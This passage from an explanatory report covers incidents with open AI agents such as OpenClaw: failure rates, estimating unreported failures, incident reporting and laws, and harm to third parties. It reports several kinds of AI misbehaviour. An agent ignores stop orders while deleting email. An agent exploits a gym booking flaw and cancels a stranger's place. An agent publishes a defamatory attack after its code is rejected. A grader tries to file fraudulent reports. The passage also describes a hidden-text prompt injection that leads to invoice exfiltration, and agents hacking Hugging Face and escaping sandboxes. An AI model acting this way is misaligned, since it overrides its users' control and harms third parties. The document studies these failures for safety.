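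The count also means little without the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. Mills reports that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. Twenty thousand incidents would mean that one run in 15 went wrong if there were 300,000 runs, but only one in 15,000 if there were 300 million.

Even a failure rate can mislead if the test runs differ from ordinary use. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, but in those tests the task could not be solved any other way. Most everyday tasks can be solved without escaping a sandbox.

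The incident rate Anthropic found in its own records depended heavily on which records it counted. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic checked more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. It found three incidents in which its models had compromised real organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000 runs (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). A much larger search found four incidents, or one in 120 million transcripts (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

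The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but this does not mean that the models had become safer. The smaller search covered tests that asked models to hack something, and most of the 481 million transcripts presumably contained no such request. The rate from the smaller search is much more useful to a developer who wants to know how often such tests go wrong.

Failure counts are more informative when we also know how much a system was used. Nobody has a measure of this for OpenClaw, but for self-driving cars there is distance driven. US regulators recorded 537 self-driving car crashes causing injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues compare these figures with the distance driven, which the industry estimates at about 26 million miles in the year to June 2024 and 75 million in the following eleven months. The periods do not match exactly, but crashes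 per mile probably fell while the number of crashes nearly doubled.

### Estimating the failures nobody reported

A developer with access to logs can find failures that nobody reported by having reviewers read a random sample of sessions. If the reviewers find a leaked password in three of 1,000 sessions, the best estimate is that leaks occur in 0.3% of sessions, regardless of how many owners noticed. This removes the bias from reporting, but the reviewers must still be able to recognise a leak in the log.

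A random sample can also indicate how much remains undiscovered. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 that estimates the chance that the next session contains a new failure mode. Reviewers count the failure modes that appear exactly once and divide by the number of sessions. If 40 failure modes appear once each in 1,000 sessions, the chance is about 4%. A large number of one-off failures suggests that reviewers have seen only some of the failure modes.

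Li, Hays and colleagues extended this idea in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) so that a developer can check the estimate after every session and stop when it is low enough. They tested it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 categories of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%.

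Paying people to read thousands of logs is expensive, so a developer might have a cheap model read them all and people check only some. The guarantee still holds with this approach. At the same 10% threshold, it reduced the number of reliable labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. But the method treats all failures alike, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sample can rule out a failure that is extremely rare and extremely harmful. OpenClaw's maintainers also have no central store of logs to sample, and the owners willing to share their logs may be more careful than other owners.

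A team can test its reviewers by planting failures in the logs. Suppose it secretly adds 50 harmless imitation leaks and the reviewers catch 20, or 40%. If they also find 30 real leaks, the estimated total of real leaks is 30 / 0.4 = 75. The estimate works only if the imitations are as hard to spot as real leaks, and a team can imitate only the failures it has thought of. Planted failures are especially useful for checking an automated reviewer, which may itself be faulty. Forlini reports that on 6 October one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

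Biologists use capture-recapture to count animals. They mark some, release them and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes how software engineers have used the same calculation to estimate the number of undiscovered defects from two independent reviewers' findings, without anyone having to plant defects.

Suppose testers find 120 failure modes in an agent, users report 90, and 18 appear on both lists. The users found 18 of the testers' 120, or 15%. If they also found 15% of all failure modes, the total is 90 / 0.15 = 600. The two lists together contain 120 + 90 − 18 = 192 failure modes, so an estimated 408 remain unknown. This estimate is uncertain because the overlap is small, and a standard 95% range for the total is roughly 370 to 790.

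That range assumes that the two sources are independent and that every failure mode is equally easy to find. In practice, testers and users tend to notice the same conspicuous failures. Suppose the agent has 100 conspicuous failure modes and 2,000 quiet ones. Testers and users each find 40 of the conspicuous ones, with 16 in common. The testers also find 80 quiet ones and the users find 50, with two in common. The lists again contain 120 and 90 failure modes with 18 in common, so the estimate is still 600, but the true total is 2,100. The estimate is too low because both groups tend to find the conspicuous failures, which increases the overlap. Failures that neither group can detect do not affect the calculation.

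The estimate can also be too high if the sources cover different kinds of failure. Akhond and colleagues found that Reddit posts about OpenClaw tended to describe problems with how people had set up their agents, while GitHub issues gave more detail about faults in the code. Two such lists might share few failures even if each were nearly complete for its own subject. Analysts can also miss a match when two people describe the same failure in different words. If they recognised only 12 of the 18 matches in the example, the estimate would rise from 600 to 900.

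In September, OpenAI and Transluce came close to providing a real case for capture-recapture. OpenAI was reviewing its own records while Transluce searched the open web, and their findings partly overlapped. But Huamani and Burke report that Transluce passed its findings to OpenAI, so the two lists were no longer independent. The method would have required each to finish its list before seeing the other's.

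## How incidents are reported

A useful incident report helps readers tell whether the model made a mistake, someone hijacked the agent, or the framework has a flaw. Any of these can cause an agent to send private documents to a stranger, so an owner who reports only "My agent leaked my invoices" gives the maintainers little to work with.

### What a useful report contains

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method that aviation investigators use to trace an accident from a pilot's mistake back to the conditions and management decisions behind it. It describes three kinds of factors, all of which can contribute to a single incident. System factors exist before an agent starts its task, such as the model's training or a fault in the framework's code. Contextual factors come with the task, such as a vague request or a malicious web page. Cognitive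 errors are mistakes visible in the agent's behaviour, such as overlooking an input or choosing a bad plan, though the term does not assume that agents think as people do.

The table below reports an invented incident. Its last column shows whether each answer is known, estimated or unknown, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reporters state.

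| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hosted model, September version, reached through the supplier's programming interface | Known |
| Framework | Release of 1 October, no local changes, one calendar skill installed | Known |
| Permissions | Read and send email, run commands; sandbox off; no approval needed to send | Known |
| Instructions | "Summarise my unread email." A memory file adds: "Help suppliers promptly." | Known |
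| Actions | 08:02 opened 14 emails; 08:03 searched for invoices; 08:04 sent three to an unfamiliar address; 08:05 posted a summary that left this out | Known |
| Outside content | One email contained hidden text asking for recent invoices; copy attached | Known |
| Harm | Two suppliers' bank details exposed; no money lost so far | Estimated |
| How found | A supplier received a fake bill and phoned the owner nine days later | Known |
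| Likely cause | The agent followed the hidden text; the memory file may have contributed | Estimated |
| Repeat test | The agent sent the invoices in 3 of 10 attempts with a dummy inbox | Known |

Knowing the model and framework versions helps maintainers group reports that share a cause and try to repeat the failure. They need both because a supplier can change a hosted model while the framework stays the same. How the model is accessed also matters. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to AI companies, the same model can operate as part of many different products, yet most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave other details to a free-text box.

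The permissions show which barrier would have prevented the harm. Requiring approval before the agent emailed a new address would probably have worked here. Sandboxing its commands would not have helped, because the agent used its email tool and never ran a command.

The instructions and the log help establish the cause. The agent opened the email with the hidden text one minute before it searched for invoices, as we would expect if the text prompted the search. If the search had come first, the maintainers would have to look for another cause, perhaps in the memory file. They also need a copy of the email to test a fix. The reporter should label the copy clearly and keep it out of the main text of the report, since an agent that sorts incoming reports could also obey the hidden instructions.

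Reports can easily omit how the owner found out about the incident, but this entry shows what the existing safeguards missed. This owner found out from a phone call, and nothing in the framework alerted them. Other owners may have had the same problem without getting a call, so the maintainers have reason to look for more cases.

Ezell and colleagues would also like investigators to see the model's written reasoning, where it exists. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described the attack, but outsiders could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as hostile and followed them anyway. This limited their ability to judge Microsoft's fix. The written reasoning might have shown which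 explanation was right, although models do not always write down the reasoning that produced their actions.

A complete log would contain the invoices the owner wants to protect. Ezell and colleagues recommend that the report include a redacted log and that the developer keep the full version for investigators. When they wrote, Anthropic kept its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after it detected a breach of its rules. Thirty days would be enough for the invented incident, but several of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in October were discovered only after months.

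With an open framework, it's possible that no one has the full record of an incident. The owner's machine has the settings and the log of actions, while the model's supplier has a record of what the model received and returned. If the owner deletes the log, the supplier cannot reconstruct what happened on the machine. A framework could make reporting easier by offering to assemble a report with the versions, permissions and relevant part of the log, and letting the owner remove private details before sending it.

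### Where a report can go

The owner now has to decide whom to tell. The main channels have different purposes, and only some of them lead to a repair.

| Channel | Who reports | Who reads it | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's security advisories | Mostly security researchers | The maintainers | A repair and public notice, or a rejection |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, anonymously if they prefer | Volunteer and staff editors | A public entry |
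| OECD monitor | Mainly journalists, through news stories | Policymakers and researchers | A public entry |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Recipients the reporter selects | Whatever each recipient offers |

Security advisories work well for reporting flaws in the framework's code, but less well for incidents in which the software worked as designed, because the maintainers may close those reports as invalid. Akhond and colleagues had a related problem when they classified users' complaints about OpenClaw. They could describe the underlying faults using the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, but they needed a second scheme to describe how those faults appeared in an agent, for example when a model disclosed a local password or kept spending money unsupervised.

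The AI Incident Database accepts reports of near misses as well as harm, so it can record a deletion that an owner stopped in time. Its editors cannot repair the software involved, and the database rarely has the evidence needed to find a cause. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases generally lack the activity logs, system details and information about tools that an investigation needs.

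The OECD's monitor also records events but doesn't repair anything. The OECD has published a common reporting framework of 29 questions, seven of them compulsory, that governments and companies can use in their own forms. The questions cover the setting, how independently the system acted and whether several systems were involved. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft form focuses more on identifying the product and its version. Reports on agents need both kinds of question. Answers to the OECD's questions would show that the agent could send email unsupervised, and answers to the Commission's would help a maintainer find the right copy of the code.

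Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Some required as few as four answers, while the American cybersecurity agency CISA required up to 20. Researchers who had found a flaw in several companies' models often did not know where to report it, and had to fill in a different form for each company. The companies had little incentive to share reports with competitors.

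Longpre and colleagues built the reporting system FLARE-AI, which builds on a proposal that Longpre and others made in 2025. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence. These answers determine the remaining questions. Six are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default.

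FLARE-AI can send one report to several recipients, which solves a problem for the invented incident, since it may concern both the framework and the model's supplier. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up repairs. It can also send a bad report to every recipient, which is a serious drawback when they are already overwhelmed. FLARE-AI does not file reports in the form that regulators require, so a company with a legal duty to report must still file separately.

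### Who has to report by law

In December 2026, most legal duties to report AI incidents fall on companies that train very large models, and apply only to extreme events.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

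The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and would not cover an agent that leaks one person's invoices. It includes death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, counts only if someone is hurt as a result. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

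Members of the public may also report incidents, through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law requires the office to review developers' reports but lets it choose whether to review the public's. Reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without names, which may reveal patterns but is unlikely to contain enough detail for another developer to reproduce a failure.

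New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. Large frontier developers must report an incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) explains that both states define "large" as more than $500 million in annual revenue and neither law is meant for small developers. The insurance publisher IRMI notes that New York's law also lets the public report incidents, but gives individuals no right to sue under it.

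Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident after learning facts that reasonably suggest one, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The main duties begin on 1 January 2028 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the trade publication The Paypers reports that the law takes effect at the start of 2027. On either account, nobody has to report under it yet.

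Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for harm but covers only "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on intended use and includes sorting job applicants but not summarising email. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody dies and two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to property and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Under the Act as adopted, Article 73 applies from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so the practical starting date depends on whether that proposal is adopted.

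The EU also has a code of practice for companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within two to 15 days, updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The code also asks them to watch research papers and news for incidents and to give users and outsiders a clear way to report them. A supplier that has signed the code could therefore have to report an OpenClaw incident if it is serious and the supplier's model contributed to it.

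The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering the framework itself. From 11 September 2026, the Act as adopted in 2024 requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The timetable for severe security incidents is similar, but the final report is due within a month.

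The Act generally doesn't cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. But an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use can be an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties and faces no fines. The OpenClaw Foundation is probably a steward, because it employs people to maintain software that companies run. If so, it would have to report actively exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development.

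The next table shows whom each law can oblige to report, assuming that the incident is serious enough.

| Law | Volunteers | Foundation | Model supplier | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No | Yes, above the computing threshold | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No | Yes, if also above the revenue threshold | No |
| Illinois SB 315, not yet in force | No | No | Yes, for frontier developers | No |
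| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Very rarely | Very rarely | Only for high-risk systems it provides | Some businesses |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Generally no | Probably, in part | For software and devices it sells | No |

If a company adapts an open agent to rank job applicants, European law may treat the company as the provider of a high-risk system, which brings additional duties. Under data protection law, a European business whose agent leaks customers' personal data usually has to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, whatever software caused the leak, but a private person using the same agent at home does not.

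The largest gap is an ordinary mistake by an agent on somebody's own computer, such as deleting a year of family photographs. No attacker has exploited a flaw, so the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply. The system is not high-risk, and the harm is far below the American thresholds. Nobody has to report the mistake, even if it happens to thousands of people. These laws also generally do not require reports of near misses, although California's provision on deceptive models can cover behaviour that has not yet harmed anyone.

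Sidhu and colleagues describe proposals to make companies report every incident and near miss, partly because harms that look trivial one at a time may be severe in total. That would be reasonable for a company that already records what its agents do. But volunteers under the same rule would have to collect records from other people's machines, which would be expensive and intrusive, and some would probably abandon their projects.

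Reporting deadlines usually begin only when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to suspect one, a weakness that stricter thresholds would not fix. Anthropic took two months to find a false tip that one of its models had sent to the police, and a 72-hour deadline would not by itself have made it look sooner. Reporting laws therefore depend on separate requirements to monitor, or on outsiders who notice what the company missed.

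### When maintainers receive too many reports

A reporting channel can also fail because too many people use it. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bug bounty, which had paid people for finding security flaws. They had received a flood of reports, which Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, called "death by a thousand slops". The reports sounded technical and named real parts of the code but described nothing an attacker could exploit.

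Language models make careless reports very quick to write. Suppose a bounty pays $500 and a careless report has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right. The expected reward is $5, which is too little for a day's work but attractive for two minutes' work with a chatbot. If the maintainers need an hour to check each report, they spend 100 hours for every real flaw they find this way. Closing the bounty removes the financial incentive, but it may drive away skilled researchers who relied on the money.

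OpenClaw had the same problem. Its maintainers counted more than half of the security reports it received in early 2026 as invalid. OpenClaw's Steinberger explains that the team used to stop everything else to handle an advisory. Doing this five times a year was annoying, but "fifteen times a day breaks the process". At 40 minutes each, even 12 reports would take one person's entire working day, before anyone wrote a fix.

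The project responded with a trust model, a document that sets out whom the software trusts and which behaviour is intended. It speeds up the sorting of reports and helps honest researchers avoid wasted work. But a report that the intended behaviour is itself dangerous can be dismissed along with the invalid ones. A separate channel for complaints about the design would prevent this.

Steinberger also wants a reproducible case, meaning steps that make the failure happen again. He prefers a "slightly broken report with a real reproduction" to a polished one without it. This requirement works very well for ordinary software flaws, which usually recur when somebody repeats the steps, but less well for a model's mistakes. In the invented incident, the agent sent the invoices in about 30% of attempts, so a maintainer who tried once would probably see nothing wrong, but ten tries would give a 97%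 chance of seeing the failure. Ten tries would miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts 99% of the time.

Maintainers who insist on a reproduction will tend to reject true reports of rare failures, including some that add up to many incidents because so many people use the agent. A detailed log is a reasonable substitute for a reproduction. Somebody could fake a log, but the model's supplier may be able to check part of it. OpenAI, for example, lets users attach a conversation's ID to a complaint, which helps the company find its own record.

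Steinberger also proposes giving more credit to people who find and repair a flaw than to people who only report one with a frightening title. This rewards the work that maintainers most need, and someone who has written a working repair has usually understood the problem. But it favors programmers. A person who receives a fraudulent message from someone else's agent cannot be expected to repair OpenClaw, and their report may reveal a harm that no programmer has seen. Credit for repairs makes sense in addition to an easy way of reporting harm, but not in place of one.

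To help manage the volume of incoming issues and proposed changes, OpenClaw sorts them with a program called ClawSweeper. An automatic sorter can safely group duplicates or request a missing version number. Letting it reject reports is riskier, because reports of the most unusual failures may look least like earlier valid reports. Maintainers could check for wrongly rejected reports by reading a random sample of the rejections.

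### What makes people report

Aviation has long experience of persuading people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after a misunderstanding about when it could descend, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. That airline warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to pass the warning on to everyone else.

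The US aviation regulator opened a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the reports. NASA still runs this Aviation Safety Reporting System. It removes names and other identifying details, looks for patterns, and sends out warnings and a newsletter. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the regulator, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA sends the pilot a dated receipt as proof of the report.

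A pilot therefore has something to gain from reporting and little to fear. But an OpenClaw owner who reports that an agent sent spam from a work account may get in trouble with an employer, or lose access to the model for breaking the supplier's rules. A supplier could copy part of the aviation scheme by promising not to suspend an owner who promptly reports an honest mistake. It could not promise protection from lawsuits, and should not be able to, since the people harmed may deserve compensation.

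Other features of aviation will be harder to copy. Pilots are trained professionals who know what a safe flight looks like and share the danger with their passengers, whereas many owners of agents have no training, and a leak may harm only the people who write to them. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of AI near misses, so there is no obvious equivalent of NASA to receive them. A university or an existing security organisation might take on that role, but it would need money and the trust of competing companies.

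In medicine, a voluntary reporting system can miss most drug side effects even when trained professionals run it. Researchers can measure this by looking for side effects in patients' records, or by following a group of patients closely, and then counting how many were reported to the official system. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 such studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

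If 94% of cases go unreported, each report represents about 17 cases on average. At 82%, it represents between five and six, and at 98%, 50. Multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the total. There is no comparable measurement for AI agents. Agents' owners may report less often than doctors, who have a professional duty to their patients, or more often when the failure costs them money.

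A later review, *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2009) by Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras, examined why health professionals don't report reactions. A common reason was the belief that only severe reactions need reporting. Some professionals lacked time or feared looking foolish if they reported a mere suspicion. A form for agent incidents can address some of this by stating that minor events and near misses are welcome and by letting people mark a cause as unknown. Requiring proof of the cause at the outset would discourage people whose suspicions might reveal a pattern.

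Medicine also divides the work of reporting in a way that could suit agents. In the United States, doctors and patients report most side effects voluntarily, but a drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected one has to tell the regulator within 15 days. The public can report without knowing the law, and the legal duty falls on an organisation with staff to investigate. For agents, this duty would fall on companies that host models or run agents as a service, even when an outsider reports the incident first. It would not cover an agent that runs on its owner's machine with a downloaded model, because no company would receive the complaint.

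## Harm to users and third parties

Supporters of public release often assume that its harm falls almost entirely on people who chose the risk, and in February 2026 even Transformer conceded that this had mostly been true so far. Users have lost files to agents' mistakes, passwords and cryptocurrency to malicious skills, and money to agents that ran all night.

Third parties, who neither installed an agent nor chose to deal with one, tend to suffer different losses from users, such as loss of privacy, reputation or a place in a queue. They are also less likely to discover the cause, so most recorded harms would involve users even if third parties were harmed just as often. Of three cases that drew wide attention in 2026, one harmed the agent's user and two harmed third parties.

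### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue directs research at Meta on keeping highly capable AI safe. In February 2026 she asked an OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small inbox of unimportant mail. Her real inbox was so large that the runtime had to condense earlier text to make room. According to Yue's account, which Willison reproduced, this removed her instruction to wait.

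Yue's screenshot shows the agent running one deletion command after another. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. One command, which the agent labelled the "nuclear option", was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

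The reported loss grew as the story spread. The academic Kate Crawford told a conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox (Ahmed, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, 2026). The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Even those emails may have been recoverable, since Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days.

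Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it answered that it did, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because the question could have reminded the model. It is also unclear whether the model received her messages to stop and carried on, or whether the runtime held them until the task was over. A stop button that works outside the model would help in either case.

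Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said that success on the small inbox had made her overconfident. That success was poor evidence because the failure could occur only once an inbox was big enough to need condensing. A laboratory could have found the problem by testing the agent on a large inbox of dummy mail, and allowing the agent to read email but not delete it would have prevented the loss. Yue's post about the failure drew close to 10 million views. She had chosen to run the agent and bore most of the loss, so her case fits the claim that harm falls on volunteers.

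### A stranger on a waiting list

In August 2026 ABC News reported a case in which an AI agent benefited its user at a stranger's expense. An Australian, whom ABC called Andrew, had asked an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's Claude to book his morning gym classes. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. Sharma (2026) recounts in *AI agent hacks gym booking system* that the agent discovered it could cancel other people's reservations. It tried this on the person at the top of the list, and Andrew moved up to third. He told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* reports that the agent apologized and said it should have used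 a dry run, which simulates a change without making it.

The stranger probably lost more than Andrew gained. The stranger was first on the waiting list and in line for the next free place, while Andrew only moved from fourth to third, which may not get him a place. Andrew learned of the harm because the agent reported it, but the stranger, if they noticed, would have had little reason to suspect somebody else's software.

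The published accounts are based on what Andrew told ABC News and on his messages with the agent. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes that many readers were suspicious because he works for a company that sells AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government intelligence and cybersecurity agency, issued a notice the next day, but it relied on the news report and does not independently confirm the story. ASD (2026) linked the case to specification gaming, in which a system technically achieves a goal in a way that conflicts with the user's intent. It advised people to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when other users may be involved.

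Andrew did not ask the agent to remove anyone, but his request was risky because he could move up only if someone ahead of him left or lost their place. A human assistant would probably have noticed this and asked him about it.

Steinberger told Information Age that the case was "pretty fun", that any similar software could have done the same, and that the latest models from the top laboratories usually refuse such actions. If he is right about the models, the stranger's protection depended on which one Andrew chose. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT, focused more on the booking system, which reportedly did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent found this existing weakness, and Andrew later used the agent to write to the software's supplier, so the episode may have led to a repair. However, a security tester with two dummy accounts could have found the same flaw without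 cancelling a real customer's reservation.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting library for the programming language Python. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him for prejudice (Willison, 2026). The agent had researched Shambaugh's background and portrayed him as a threatened gatekeeper, according to The Decoder.

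Shambaugh gives two ordinary reasons for the rejection in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in each new contribution, and he had set this task aside to help beginners join the project. He had spent longer describing the task than he would have needed to write the code himself. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

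The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and published its SOUL.md file. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reproduces the text, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to let people intimidate it. The file also included the line "Don't be an asshole" and contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator could not say how some of the more combative lines got there.

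The operator said he neither requested the attack nor read it before the agent published it. He usually sent only short messages, and when the agent mentioned negative feedback he told it to act more professionally. He apologised to Shambaugh but had left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

An anonymous operator has an obvious reason to blame the software. Shambaugh believes him, but argues that it makes little difference whether he ordered the attack, because either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. It may make little difference to the victim, but it matters more for prevention. If the operator ordered the attack, he used a new tool to harass someone, and the threat of punishment might deter the next person. If he did not, a well-meaning operator could cause the same harm, and requiring approval before an agent publishes anything would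 be more useful.

About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then published an article with invented quotations from him, and later admitted that AI had generated them. Shambaugh therefore had to correct the article's false account as well as the agent's. He worries about what such a record could do to someone looking for a job.

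Keeping an agent away from its owner's data can leave other people no safer. The operator had followed some standard security advice by running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected his files but not Shambaugh, because the agent needed only a public blog to attack him. The operator also switched between models from different companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

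### People who wrote to a user, and employers

People whose messages leak through a friend's agent may never find out, unlike Shambaugh, who knew that an agent had attacked him. They also didn't agree to the risk and had no settings they could change.

Whether harm falls "almost entirely" on volunteers therefore depends on whether one counts the people affected or compares how badly each is harmed. If a thief copies an inbox containing messages from 500 people, 500 of the 501 people affected are third parties. The owner may still suffer most, because the thief can use the stolen passwords, while most of the correspondents have only trivial messages exposed. But one of them may have written about an illness or sent a copy of a passport, and could be harmed more seriously than the rest.

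Employers face a similar problem when staff install agents without asking, since an agent on a work account may be able to read customers' records. *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) reports the security executive Ben Seri's view that large companies would be slow to adopt software they could not control. But employees may still install OpenClaw on work laptops after their company has rejected it. Transformer reported warnings that employees might expose company secrets in this way, though it did not describe a confirmed case. An employer can block the software or discipline the employee, but its customers can do neither.

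### Why the risk to others goes uncounted

A user deciding whether to install an agent weighs the time it may save against what it might do to their own files and money. A developer weighs the fun, reputation or income from a release against the risk of embarrassment or a lawsuit. Neither has to weigh the risk to other people at the gym. Economists call harm that falls on people outside a decision an external cost.

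The table gives an invented example of how external costs lead a developer to release too early. Each month of testing halves the expected harm but costs the developer and users $1 million in benefits lost to the delay.

| Months of testing before release | Expected harm to users | Expected harm to third parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.0m | $18.0m | $24.0m |
| 1 | $3.0m | $9.0m | $12.0m |
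| 2 | $1.5m | $4.5m | $6.0m |
| 3 | $0.75m | $2.25m | $3.0m |
| 4 | $0.38m | $1.12m | $1.5m |
| 5 | $0.19m | $0.56m | $0.75m |

If the developer and users consider only themselves, they will stop after two months, because a third month would cost them $1 million and save them $0.75 million. If everybody's losses count, the third month saves $3 million and the fourth $1.5 million, so both are worthwhile, but the fifth is not. The developer therefore releases two months too early. This assumes the developer cares about users' losses as much as users do, which is optimistic when the software is free and the developer owes users nothing.

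An early release can also benefit people who have no part in the decision. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman that it was a good thing hobbyists had tried OpenClaw first, because "we will learn a lot about the ecosystem" before businesses adopt such agents. If each month of delay also costs other people $1 million in lessons they could have used, the best release date in the example moves from four months to three. Releasing after two months would be right only if those lessons were worth more than $2 million a month, twice what the developer and users gain.

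This complicates the case for making developers pay. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, defends strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if nobody proves they were careless. It argues that this rule makes developers pay only for the harm they cause. That is a good answer to the problem in the table for a company that charges for its agent. But a volunteer who gives software away collects very little of the benefit, so having to pay for all the harm could prevent releases that do more good than harm.

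With open software, the most optimistic developer tends to decide for everyone whether a system is released. If ten programmers could each release a similar framework, and each independently has a 10% chance of badly underestimating its dangers, the chance that at least one will do so is about 65%.

### Who pays

A stranger harmed by an agent might seek compensation from the user, the framework's developers, the model's supplier, or a business whose weak security made the harm possible. The agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued. Kate Crawford warns of "accountability laundering", in which companies avoid blame by saying that the algorithm did it.

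Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, such as that the defendant was careless and that this carelessness caused the harm.

The first prominent legal test concerns a company's own research. In September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, and cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, *Anthropic Flags AI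 Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, 2026).

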